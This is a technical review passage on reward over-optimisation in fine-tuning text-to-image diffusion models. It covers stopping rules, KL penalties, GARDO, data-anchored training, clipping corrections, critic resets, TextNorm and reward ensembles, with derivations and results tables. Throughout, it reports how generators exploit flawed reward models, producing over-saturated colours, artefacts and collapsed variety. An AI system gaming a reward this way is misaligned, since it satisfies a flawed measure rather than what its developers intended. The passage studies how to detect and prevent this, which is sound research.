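### A stopping rule

Many developers decide when to stop training by inspecting samples as it runs. Zhang and colleagues note that both DDPO and AlignProp rely on this, and that it is hard to scale up. *DiT-Air* (2025) used early stopping after HPSv2 gave very high scores to some poor pictures, and reports that this reduced structural artefacts and improved agreement with the prompt.

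The following procedure makes the decision less dependent on one person's eye or one flawed score.

1. **Fix the test before training.** Choose a set of prompts that training won't use, several held-out metrics from different families, a measure of variety and the limits that will count as a warning. Use the same prompts and starting noise at every checkpoint.
2. **Measure the noise.** Generate two sets of pictures from the reference model with different starting noise, and compare their scores. Ignore later changes that are no larger than this difference.
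3. **Save checkpoints at regular steps in the proxy reward.** If the proxy rises quickly, checkpoints spaced by training time may skip the peak altogether.
4. **Require more than one warning.** With eight independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 34% chance that at least one gives a false alarm at any checkpoint. A safer signal is a fall in two metrics from different families at two checkpoints in a row. A large loss of variety or a rise in disagreement should also prompt a closer look.
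5. **Ask people at preset points even without a warning.** The automatic metrics may all have missed the same exploit.
6. **Train a little past the first warning.** A peak is only recognisable once quality has started to fall, and the earlier checkpoints are still available.
7. **Have people compare the best candidates.** Take two or three checkpoints from around the suspected peak, along with the reference model, and compare them directly without telling the raters which is which. If two checkpoints are too close to separate, keep the earlier one, which has usually moved less from the reference model.
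8. **Test the winner again.** Use new prompts and new raters, because the winning checkpoint probably owes part of its lead to luck. If five equally good checkpoints each faced the reference model in 780 comparisons, the best result would be about two percentage points too high on average.

If no checkpoint beats the reference model, the right choice is to keep the reference model. This can happen, as the Arena results for Ideogram 4 showed.

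*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping halts training before the collapse but leaves the cause of reward hacking in place. A stopping rule can find the best checkpoint in a particular run, but to get a better one, a developer has to change the training or the reward.

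## Keeping the model close to its starting point during training

The KL penalty is meant to keep the generator producing the kinds of images that reward models were trained to score, so that it encounters fewer of their scoring errors. But the penalty limits changes that improve the images as well as those that degrade them, and much of the recent work on it tries to reduce this drawback.

### How to compute the penalty for a diffusion model

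At each denoising step, the developer gives the same noisy image x_t to the tuned network and to a frozen copy of the reference network. Each network puts out the mean of a Gaussian for the next image, μ for the tuned model and μ_ref for the reference model. The sampler sets the variance σ², so it is the same for both. The KL divergence for the step is

KL = |μ − μ_ref|² / (2σ²)

This follows from the definition of the divergence. For a next image y, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is (|y − μ_ref|² − |y − μ|²) / (2σ²). The tuned model draws y from a distribution centred on μ, so the difference between the two squared distances has mean |μ − μ_ref|².

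Suppose the noisy image has 10,000 values, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two means differ by 0.001 in every value. The squared distance between the means is 0.01, and dividing it by twice the noise variance (2 × 0.01) gives a KL penalty of 0.5 nats. Doubling the difference raises the penalty to 2 nats, because it grows with the square of the difference. The penalty therefore has little effect on small changes and a strong effect on large ones.

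The developer adds up these divergences over all the steps. Fan and colleagues proved that this sum is never less than the divergence between the two models' finished pictures. Both models start from the same random noise, so the sum equals the divergence between their complete denoising paths. Ignoring the intermediate images cannot increase that divergence. The penalty can therefore exceed the divergence between the finished pictures. For example, a tuned model that produced the same pictures by different paths would still be penalised.

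Changing an early step changes the noisy images that later steps receive, and therefore the later divergences. Fan and colleagues also leave this indirect effect out of the penalty's gradient to save computation, and report that training works well without it.

For flow-matching models, Liu and colleagues write the same divergence in terms of the predicted velocities v and v_ref:

KL = (Δt/2) · (σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)² · |v − v_ref|²

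Here Δt is the length of the step and σ_t sets how much noise the sampler adds. They choose σ_t = a · √(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant. Substituting this gives

KL = (Δt/2) · (1/a + a/2)² · ((1 − t)/t) · |v − v_ref|²

Since t falls from 1 to 0 as the picture emerges, the penalty for the same difference in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The penalty therefore restricts changes to fine detail much more than changes to layout. That probably suits a reward for arranging objects, where the useful changes are in the layout and much of the damage is in the texture. It should protect less against layouts all becoming alike.

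The penalty also depends on the constant a. Reducing a from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the penalty for the same difference in velocity by 2.25, so a given β can constrain the model tightly with one sampler and loosely with another.

### DPOK and Flow-GRPO

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with and without it, using the single prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the pictures had high average ImageReward and aesthetic scores. The paper plots these averages, taken over 50 pictures per model, as bars without printed values.

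The reported scores come from larger runs, which all used the penalty, so there is no run without it for comparison. On 104 prompts from the MS-COCO collection, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of varied test prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. The training used only 50,000 generated pictures, so the stable aesthetic score may be due as much to the short training as to the penalty.

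In their single-prompt runs, Fan and colleagues penalised divergence from the starting model only lightly. They multiplied the reward by 10 and the divergence, summed over the denoising steps, by 0.01, so a gain of 0.1 in ImageReward could offset 100 nats of divergence. The penalty may still restrain training, because the summed divergence can be much larger than the divergence of the finished images.

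Liu and colleagues provide clearer evidence, from runs with and without the penalty. As described earlier, it preserved picture quality in their lettering experiment at a cost of only 0.01 in text accuracy, and it prevented the collapse into near-identical pictures in their PickScore experiment. They also trained with the penalty on GenEval, where the reward for a counting prompt is

reward = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

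If a prompt asks for three deer and the picture shows four, the reward would be 0.67. For prompts about colour or position, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right colour or position. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while the automatic quality scores hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues got these results by tuning β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. Kwa and colleagues worried about this kind of training when rewards are heavy-tailed, but text accuracy and GenEval can't exceed 1, so the danger doesn't arise here. Liu and colleagues also found that training with the penalty takes longer to reach the same reward.

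### Penalising only the doubtful pictures

He et al. argue that the penalty is needed only where the proxy reward is misleading, and that penalising every picture wastes training time. Their method, GARDO, changes ordinary penalised training in three ways.

It applies the penalty only to the pictures with the highest disagreement scores, initially the top 10%. A picture's score is high when it ranks well on the proxy but poorly on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. The penalised share grows by a tenth if a batch's average disagreement is higher than any in the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth if it is lower than all of them. As noted earlier, this average is zero when no pictures tie, so the rule in effect responds to ties. More pictures tie as more of them earn the full reward, which lowers the average and would shrink the penalised share just when the proxy provides little further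 training signal. He and colleagues report that the share stayed around 10% in practice.

GARDO also replaces the reference model during training. It copies the current model into the reference whenever the KL term exceeds 0.0001, and at least once every 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model can move away from its starting point, rather than how far it can move in total. A run of 2,000 steps replaces the reference at least about 20 times. If the square root of the divergence behaves like a distance, 20 equal moves in the same direction produce 400 times the divergence of one.

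The last change rewards variety. For each picture, GARDO finds the most similar other picture in the group and measures the cosine distance between their DINOv3 features. If the picture's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by this distance, so an exact duplicate gets zero advantage, however high its reward. Pictures with below-average rewards keep their full negative advantage, so the model gains nothing by making them unusual.

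The printed formula has a side effect that He and colleagues don't discuss. These distances are mostly far below 1, so multiplying by them shrinks nearly every positive advantage but leaves the negative ones at full size. The model then learns more from avoiding poor pictures than from imitating good ones, which may itself help preserve variety.

#### The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

He and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 steps on GenEval. They measured the other scores on DrawBench's 200 prompts, with four pictures for each. "No division" means they did not divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that can magnify tiny differences in score.

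| Training on GenEval | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Penalty on every picture, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
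| GARDO without the variety reward | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The uniform penalty protected image quality very well. HPSv3 rose above its original value, but GenEval reached only 0.81. This run also dropped the division, but comparing it with the run that used neither the penalty nor the division shows that dropping the division explains little of the protection.

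GARDO reached 0.95 and avoided about 86% of the fall in HPSv3 seen without a penalty. Its HPSv3 score still ended 0.43 below the untuned model's.

The lettering runs look similar, except that the uniform penalty cost less of the reward:

| Training on text accuracy | Steps | Text accuracy | GenEval | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
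| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No penalty, no division | 600 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 28.0 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on every picture, no division | 600 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the variety reward | 600 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 5.03 | 22.41 | 0.87 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5.07 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
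| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 5.02 | 22.31 | 0.87 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

Between steps 600 and 1,400 of the GARDO run, text accuracy rose, the CLIP score stayed the same, and every other measure fell slightly. These measures were still declining, though much more slowly than without a penalty.

Some of the other scores, which He and colleagues call unseen, do affect training. GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to choose which pictures to penalise. Training doesn't maximise them directly, but it holds the model back where they disagree with the proxy. The variety measure isn't independent either, because it uses the same DINOv3 features as the variety reward. PickScore, the CLIP score and HPSv3 are more independent checks. After GenEval training, GARDO scores slightly below the untuned model on two of them, and the CLIP score measures much the same thing as GenEval. The tables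 contain no human ratings.

The benefit of choosing which pictures to penalise is also uncertain. GARDO used β = 0.04 on about a tenth of the pictures, an average of 0.004 per picture, while the uniform penalty used 0.01. Some of GARDO's speed may therefore come from a smaller total penalty. A uniform penalty of 0.004, or a penalty of 0.04 on a random tenth of the pictures, would test this. The tables include neither test, and they don't separate the effect of choosing pictures from the effect of replacing the reference model.

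### Does a penalty only slow training down?

Gao and colleagues found that, in their language models, the penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues say this isn't true of their image generator, because a penalised model can eventually match the unpenalised model's reward without losing quality.

He and colleagues' best evidence on this comes from DiffusionNFT, a different training method. DiffusionNFT sorts generated pictures into good and bad and trains the velocity network directly on them, without computing the probability of each denoising step.

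| DiffusionNFT on GenEval | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Uniform penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Uniform penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 5.23 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

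After 1,200 steps, the penalised model reached 0.90 on GenEval with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. If the penalty only slowed training, the unpenalised model would have had about the same HPSv3 score when it passed 0.90 on GenEval, then lost more than 4 HPSv3 points while gaining its last 0.04 on GenEval. That is possible but unlikely. He and colleagues don't report the unpenalised model's HPSv3 score when it passed 0.90, which would show whether the penalty did more than slow training in this run.

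In the same run, the penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation. Between steps 400 and 1,200, GenEval rose from 0.72 to 0.90 while HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all fell. Even with a penalty, saved checkpoints are still needed to find where quality peaked.

The image evidence mostly supports Liu and colleagues. At a similar proxy reward, penalised models score better on held-out metrics, although human raters have not confirmed this in these experiments. The extra training can take a long time. In the experiments by He and colleagues, each step took about 49 seconds on eight GPUs, so 2,000 steps took about 27 hours, and the model trained with the uniform penalty still did not get past 0.81.

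### Can a fixed reference hold back a better model?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model can preserve that model's mistakes. For the prompt "Four roses", the original Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Fan and colleagues' training replaced the whiskey with flowers and raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12. A strong enough penalty would have pulled the model back towards drawing whiskey.

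The tilted distribution shows whether a penalty blocks a change or only delays it. Suppose the reference model draws ten objects correctly in 1% of its pictures and draws nine in the rest, and the reward is 1.0 for a correct picture and 0.9 for the others. With β = 0.04, even perfect training would raise the correct share only to about 11%. With β = 0.01, the limit is above 99%, so the penalty slows the change but hardly restricts the result. The β in real training code may not be on exactly this scale.

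He and colleagues ran a similar test by training on pictures of one to nine objects, then asking for ten or eleven:

| Training | Accuracy on trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

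After 2,000 steps, the stronger penalty had clearly limited the model's improvement. The model with the weaker penalty was less accurate on the trained numbers than the one without a penalty, but did almost as well on the new numbers. GARDO did best on the new numbers, particularly ten.

This supports the objection when the penalty is strong. A moderate penalty seems to delay improvement rather than prevent it, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with a fixed reference. Replacing the reference saves time but removes the fixed limit on how far the model can drift.

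### Why a penalty doesn't guarantee variety

GX-Chen and colleagues raise another objection in the title of a 2025 paper cited by He and colleagues, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the kinds of output it could make. The tilted distribution shows how a penalised model can collapse this way even if training works perfectly.

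Suppose a reference model makes equal numbers of photographs and paintings, and the reward model scores photographs 0.1 higher. The best model for this objective makes 73% photographs with β = 0.1 and more than 99% with β = 0.02. If two styles score the same, one that is ten times rarer than the other in the reference model stays ten times rarer at every β.

In a small simulation, He and colleagues assigned high rewards to several clusters of points. The reference model produced one of these clusters only a tenth as often as the others. The trained model failed to raise its reward when β was large and collapsed when β was small. When they added the variety reward, it found every cluster.

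The results on real image generators are mixed. In the GenEval runs with GRPO, the uniform penalty kept variety at 21.73, almost the same as the untuned model's 21.84. With DiffusionNFT, variety fell to 13.87 despite the penalty, while HPSv3 rose well above its original value. Even GARDO reached only 14.57 with DiffusionNFT. These results support the objection that variety can fall sharply despite a penalty, but the GRPO runs show that this isn't inevitable. The loss seems to depend on the training method as well as on β.

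The standard penalty is weakest at the early denoising steps, which settle the layout, and this may contribute to the loss of variety. DiverseGRPO, described in a survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues, uses a stronger penalty early and relaxes it later. It also gives a bonus to pictures from rare groups. Liu and colleagues report a 13% to 18% gain in variety at matching quality, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

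### Anchoring the model to a set of pictures

The usual penalty depends on the reference network's predictions for pictures that the tuned model makes. If those pictures are unlike anything in its training data, its predictions may be a poor guide. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, use a fixed dataset as the anchor instead. Their method, DDRL, raises the relative reward of generated pictures while keeping the ordinary diffusion loss low on the dataset, which can contain real or synthetic pictures. In outline, training maximises

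average relative reward − β · diffusion loss on the dataset

This corresponds to penalising the *forward* KL divergence, which averages ln(p_data / p) over pictures from the dataset. The usual penalty averages ln(p / p_ref) over pictures from the tuned model.

The direction of the divergence affects how much variety the tuned model keeps. Suppose the dataset and the reference model both contain half photographs and half paintings, and the tuned model makes only 1% paintings. The usual divergence is 0.64 nats and the forward one is 1.61. If paintings become one in a million, the usual divergence rises only to 0.69, while the forward one reaches 6.2. The usual penalty therefore does little to stop a model from abandoning a style, while the forward penalty strongly discourages it.

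The forward divergence penalises new exploits less. If a tenth of the tuned model's pictures have an artefact found in one in a million pictures in the data, the usual divergence is 1.06 nats and the forward one is 0.11. However, every picture comes from the same network, so training on clean pictures may also keep the generated textures clean. This would fit the earlier ImageReward experiment, in which grainy artefacts became common after the researchers removed the extra training on ordinary captioned pictures.

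In their abstract, Ye and colleagues describe DDRL as robust to reward hacking and mention image and video experiments that used more than a million H100 GPU-hours. In one video experiment, they compared starting DDRL from the pretrained model with starting it after supervised fine-tuning. The rewards were comparable, and the diffusion loss was 0.119 without the fine-tuning and 0.121 with it. This suggests developers can skip the separate fine-tuning stage, but the experiment didn't test whether a dataset protects quality better than a KL penalty.

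An older result is a reason for some caution about the forward penalty. Fan and colleagues tried it in reward-weighted fine-tuning, using pictures from the original model as the data. There, the penalty amounts to adding a constant to every reward. With a constant of 2, pictures that score 1 and 3 get weights of 3 and 5 instead of 1 and 3. The penalty raised the aesthetic score slightly, but even a large constant didn't improve visual quality much, and it tended to lower ImageReward. The effect may differ with better pictures or with reinforcement learning.

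### Correcting the clipping step

Clipping limits each update through w, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, GRPO-Guard found that the average of w drifts below 1 as training goes on, while the clipping range stays centred on 1.

For Gaussian steps, the ratio w should typically be below 1. If the two versions of the model differ by D nats at a step, ln w averages −D over the old model's samples. The true average of w is still exactly 1 because rare samples have very large ratios, but an ordinary batch usually won't include them.

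This weakens the safeguard, because when w is below the range, clipping stops the model from moving further away from a bad picture but not from moving towards a good one. Training can then keep pushing the model towards high-scoring pictures with little restraint. The range can also be very narrow. In He and colleagues' experiments, it extended only 0.01% either side of 1, so even a slight drift matters.

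GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average ratio so that the ratios centre on 1 again. For example, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 become about 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01. It also adjusts the size of each update according to how far the ratio is from 1, so that extreme ratios can't dominate. The survey reports that the method stabilises clipping and prevents the ratios from collapsing, but gives no picture-quality scores for it. Even with a perfectly centred range, clipping only limits how far the model moves from its recent version, so GRPO-Guard can't replace an anchor to the original model.

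### Resetting the critic

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the cross-reward test described earlier, restrain training without anchoring the model to its starting point. Their method, TDPO-R, uses a *critic*, a small network that predicts the final reward from a noisy intermediate image. Each denoising step is trained on the actual final reward minus this prediction. The generator and the critic are both updated once for every denoising step.

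Zhang and colleagues suspected that the critic overfits to the pictures it sees early in training. To counter this, they measure how active each of its neurons is:

activity = neuron's average absolute output / average for its layer

Every ten epochs, Zhang and colleagues give new random weights to only the neurons with activity above zero. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting the inactive neurons instead, because they seemed to be wasted capacity. But when Zhang and colleagues tried this, over-optimisation became worse. Resetting all neurons also made it worse, though less so. Resetting the active neurons in the generator's own trainable layers made it forget what it had learned.

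When Zhang and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score in their cross-reward test, TDPO-R had higher ImageReward scores than a version with a KL penalty at the same aesthetic score. They conclude that resetting works better than the penalty, but their evidence is plotted curves from automatic scorers. Their list of settings also doesn't include the penalty's strength, and a better-tuned penalty might have done as well.

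Their explanation for the effect is also uncertain. They suggest that inactive neurons act as a form of regularisation, but their measurements allow a simpler explanation. The inactive neurons stayed inactive throughout training, and their number grew when the active ones were reset. The critic therefore had fewer working neurons and kept losing what it had learned, so it may have become too weak to guide the generator towards finer ways of exploiting the reward. Comparing TDPO-R with a critic that is small from the start would help to tell the two explanations apart.

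## Making the reward harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far training can exploit a flawed reward, but it doesn't fix the flaw. Developers can also change the reward so that an exploit no longer raises it. The generator may then learn a different exploit that relies on something the new reward doesn't measure.

### Comparing the prompt with near misses

A preference model may give a striking picture of three dogs a high score for the prompt "two dogs", because part of its score doesn't depend on the prompt. To correct this, Kim and colleagues developed TextNorm, which scores the picture against the real prompt c and several near-miss prompts, c_1 to c_m. The new reward is the real prompt's share of the total:

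TextNorm(x, c) = e^(r(x, c)/τ) / (e^(r(x, c)/τ) + e^(r(x, c_1)/τ) + … + e^(r(x, c_m)/τ))

This is the softmax function, and τ is a temperature that sets how much small differences count. In this invented example, τ is 1 and the only near miss is "three dogs":

| Picture | Score for "two dogs" | Score for "three dogs" | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photo of two dogs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Striking photo of three dogs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

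The original reward prefers the wrong picture, 1.2 to 0.8, but TextNorm prefers the right one.

We can see why by splitting the reward, as before, into a(x), the picture's average score across all prompts, and m(x, c), which depends on the prompt. Every term in the fraction contains the factor e^(a(x)/τ), so this factor cancels. A colour filter that added 1 to the picture's score for every prompt would therefore leave TextNorm unchanged. This prevents the easiest exploit of a preference model, a style that scores well whatever the prompt.

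The near misses have to be close to the real prompt. For simple prompts, Kim and colleagues used rules to change the number or the object. For the rest, they gave GPT-4 examples of typical failures and asked it to write alternatives. For "An umbrella on top of a spoon", their examples include an umbrella to the left of a spoon and a spoon alone.

On the TIA2 benchmark of labelled pictures, PickScore had an AUROC of 0.764. Normalising it with random, unrelated prompts lowered this to 0.641, while near misses raised it to 0.780. This is probably because messy pictures more often have the wrong content, so a(x) carries some useful information. Random prompts cancel a(x) without replacing that information, whereas near misses add a direct check of the details that generators tend to get wrong.

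#### What happened when they optimised it

The version of TextNorm that Kim and colleagues optimised also combines two reward models, ImageReward and PickScore. Combining them raised the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.822, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gain over PickScore. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble of the raw scores, so it doesn't show how much the near misses add to an ensemble. The results below therefore measure the joint effect of the near misses and the second reward model.

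The best-of-n test used 90 prompts and n of 16, 64 and 256. Annotators compared the four highest-scoring pictures for each prompt. On matching the prompt, TextNorm's pictures won two to three times as often as they lost against those chosen by ImageReward and PickScore, with similar or slightly lower image quality. As n grew, the pictures BLIP-2 chose became visibly worse, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic.

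They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of these prompts. For reward-weighted fine-tuning, they generated 100 pictures per prompt and trained on the best ten. In comparisons of how well pictures matched the prompt, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost, and image quality was comparable or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, prompt matching improved even more, but image quality fell.

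Kim and colleagues suspect that this is because they tuned TextNorm on TIA2's labels, which mostly concern the match with the prompt. The formula also contributes, because cancelling a(x) removes the reward for attractive pictures along with the reward for exploits. An ugly picture that clearly shows two dogs can therefore score close to 1. The problem is less visible with reward-weighted fine-tuning, which only imitates pictures from the original generator, than with reinforcement learning, which can move well beyond them.

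The human results may also be somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tuned the temperature and the ensemble's penalty, though only lightly, on the benchmark that supplied the prompts for training and evaluation. The averages also hide some failures. For the prompt "one automobile", PickScore ranked every good picture above every bad one, while TextNorm's AUROC was 0.08. This difference may be based on very few bad pictures, since a generator rarely gets such an easy prompt wrong.

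### The same comparison without a reward model

The self-scoring reward that made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures simpler had a similar flaw. It measured how accurately the generator could remove noise from its own picture, which is easier when the picture is plain. Lee and colleagues replaced it with the difference between the generator's errors with and without the prompt:

D = ln(error without the prompt) − ln(error with the prompt)

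If a busy background doubles both errors, D stays the same. D rises only if the prompt helps the generator remove the noise. D therefore cancels the effect of complexity, much as TextNorm cancels the effect of style.

On the test prompts, D ranked the more correct of two pictures higher in 60% of pairs for object prompts and 63% for lettering, compared with 48% and 51% for the old self-score. D's correlation with visual complexity was only 0.12 for object prompts and 0.11 for lettering. Comparing the real prompt with a random one instead of an empty one worked about as well. Random prompts made PickScore worse, but the old self-score was already close to guessing, so it contained no useful information for them to remove.

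Lee and colleagues trained the generator on D for 2,000 steps, using lettering prompts. Text accuracy rose from 0.626 to 0.704, GenEval from 0.687 to 0.706 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. The pictures became slightly more complex.

A generator could exploit this reward by becoming worse at removing noise without the prompt, which would raise D without improving any picture. Lee and colleagues checked for this by measuring both errors on a fixed set of pictures before and after training. The error without the prompt had fallen slightly and the error with it had barely changed, so this exploit hadn't appeared. But 63% is a weak signal. Text accuracy fell from 0.722 at step 1,520 to a lower value at step 2,000, while ImageReward and HPSv2.1 rose slightly. The fall is small and comes from a single run, so it may be chance.

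### Combining several reward models

If an exploit fools one reward model but not another, combining them makes it less profitable. The simplest combination of k models is the mean:

r_mean = (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

Kim and colleagues also used a version that subtracts a penalty when the models disagree:

r_penalised = r_mean − λ · (average of (r_i − r_mean)²)

Suppose two models score a picture 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the average squared difference from the mean is 0.16, so with λ = 1 the reward is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. A picture that both models score 0.5 gets a higher reward, 0.5, because the models don't disagree.

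The penalty is fairly mild. If an exploit gets 1.0 from one model and 0.3 from the other, its reward is 0.53, which is still higher than that of the picture with two scores of 0.5. A larger λ would reverse this, but it would also penalise good pictures that one model happens to underrate. Taking the lowest score is stricter, because an exploit then has to raise the score from whichever model scores the picture lowest.

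None of these combinations helps if both models overrate the same picture. If both score an exploit at 0.9, the combined reward is 0.9, with no penalty. Averaging also does not remove the errors that the models share, so adding a closely related reward model helps as little as adding a closely related held-out metric.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles on language models, using a large reward model in place of human raters as Gao and colleagues had. Penalising disagreement among the ensemble's members or taking their lowest score nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n, and did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their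 members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even with separate pretraining, some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake.

ImageReward and PickScore differ more than that because they have different backbones and training data, so each can correct some of the other's errors. In an example from Kim and colleagues, ImageReward scored one picture higher for its real prompt, "a deer and an orange", than for any near-miss prompt, while PickScore scored it slightly higher for "a deer and two oranges". For another picture, PickScore favoured the real prompt, while ImageReward strongly favoured "a deer".

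#### Combining a preference model with an object detector

HPS and the object detector Grounding DINO have almost opposite weaknesses, so each should compensate for the other's. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on both and got a higher overall WISE score than with either reward alone, but the images still had over-saturated colours and malformed objects.

Adding more rewards hardly helped. T2I-R1, an existing recipe, combines HPS, the detector, the prompt-matching judge ORM and a model that answers questions about the picture. With this combination, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.392 on WISE, compared with 0.379 with just HPS and the detector. The larger Janus-Pro scored 0.516 with either combination. The extra rewards mostly check content again, and ORM usually gives clean and defective pictures the same score, so it can do little to discourage defects such as a bent tennis racket.

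Combining rewards also raises a problem of scale. HPS scores for the same prompt may differ by hundredths while detector scores differ by tenths, so a plain sum would mostly follow the detector. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues describe Multi-GRPO, which computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, A^(1) to A^(K), and then combines them with chosen weights:

A_i = w_1 · A_i^(1) + … + w_K · A_i^(K)

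Normalisation gives each reward the influence that the developer intended, whatever its scale, but it can also magnify meaningless differences. If every picture in a group shows the right objects, the remaining differences between detector scores may be noise, yet after normalisation they count as much as real differences in HPS.

### A separate penalty for defects

Since none of their rewards reliably penalised malformed objects, Hong and colleagues built one that does. ArtifactReward asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture has unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

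ArtifactReward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

An automatic procedure rewrites the question and leaves the model's weights fixed. It starts with a simple question, collects pictures the model gets wrong, has a language model analyse the errors and revise the question, and keeps the versions that work best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate styles and surreal content.

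In the test of 202 clean and defective pairs, ArtifactReward's accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers.

This figure may be too high. Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 labelled pictures, and the paper describes no split between those pictures and the test pairs. Some pictures may be in both sets, and the other scorers had no chance to adapt to them. Rewriting a question allows less memorisation than retraining a network, but it could still favour wording that suits these pictures. Even without overlap, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

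The training results are better evidence, because they come from a separate benchmark. GPT-4o graded the pictures for WISE, and the table shows each grade without and with ArtifactReward:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic grade, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic grade, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
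| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons. The most convincing case is the larger model trained on HPS, because HPS alone had lowered realism below the untuned model's level. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above that level and increased the overall WISE score from 0.451 to 0.488, compared with 0.469 for the untuned model.

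The aesthetic grade fell whenever HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, so the grade may have fallen partly because an exploit was removed. The smaller model trained on the detector had produced plain pictures, and its aesthetic grade rose.

The benefit was smaller when the original rewards were already well balanced. On another benchmark with automatic judges, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector barely changed the larger model's total score, from 1.016 to 1.015.

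Whether ArtifactReward stops an exploit depends on its weight. In the handbag and toaster example, HPS scored the defective picture higher than the clean one, 0.290 to 0.227, and so did ORM, 1.0 to 0.60. ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher, 0.79 to 0.44. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS puts the clean picture ahead, but adding it to ORM leaves the defective picture narrowly ahead, 1.44 to 1.39.

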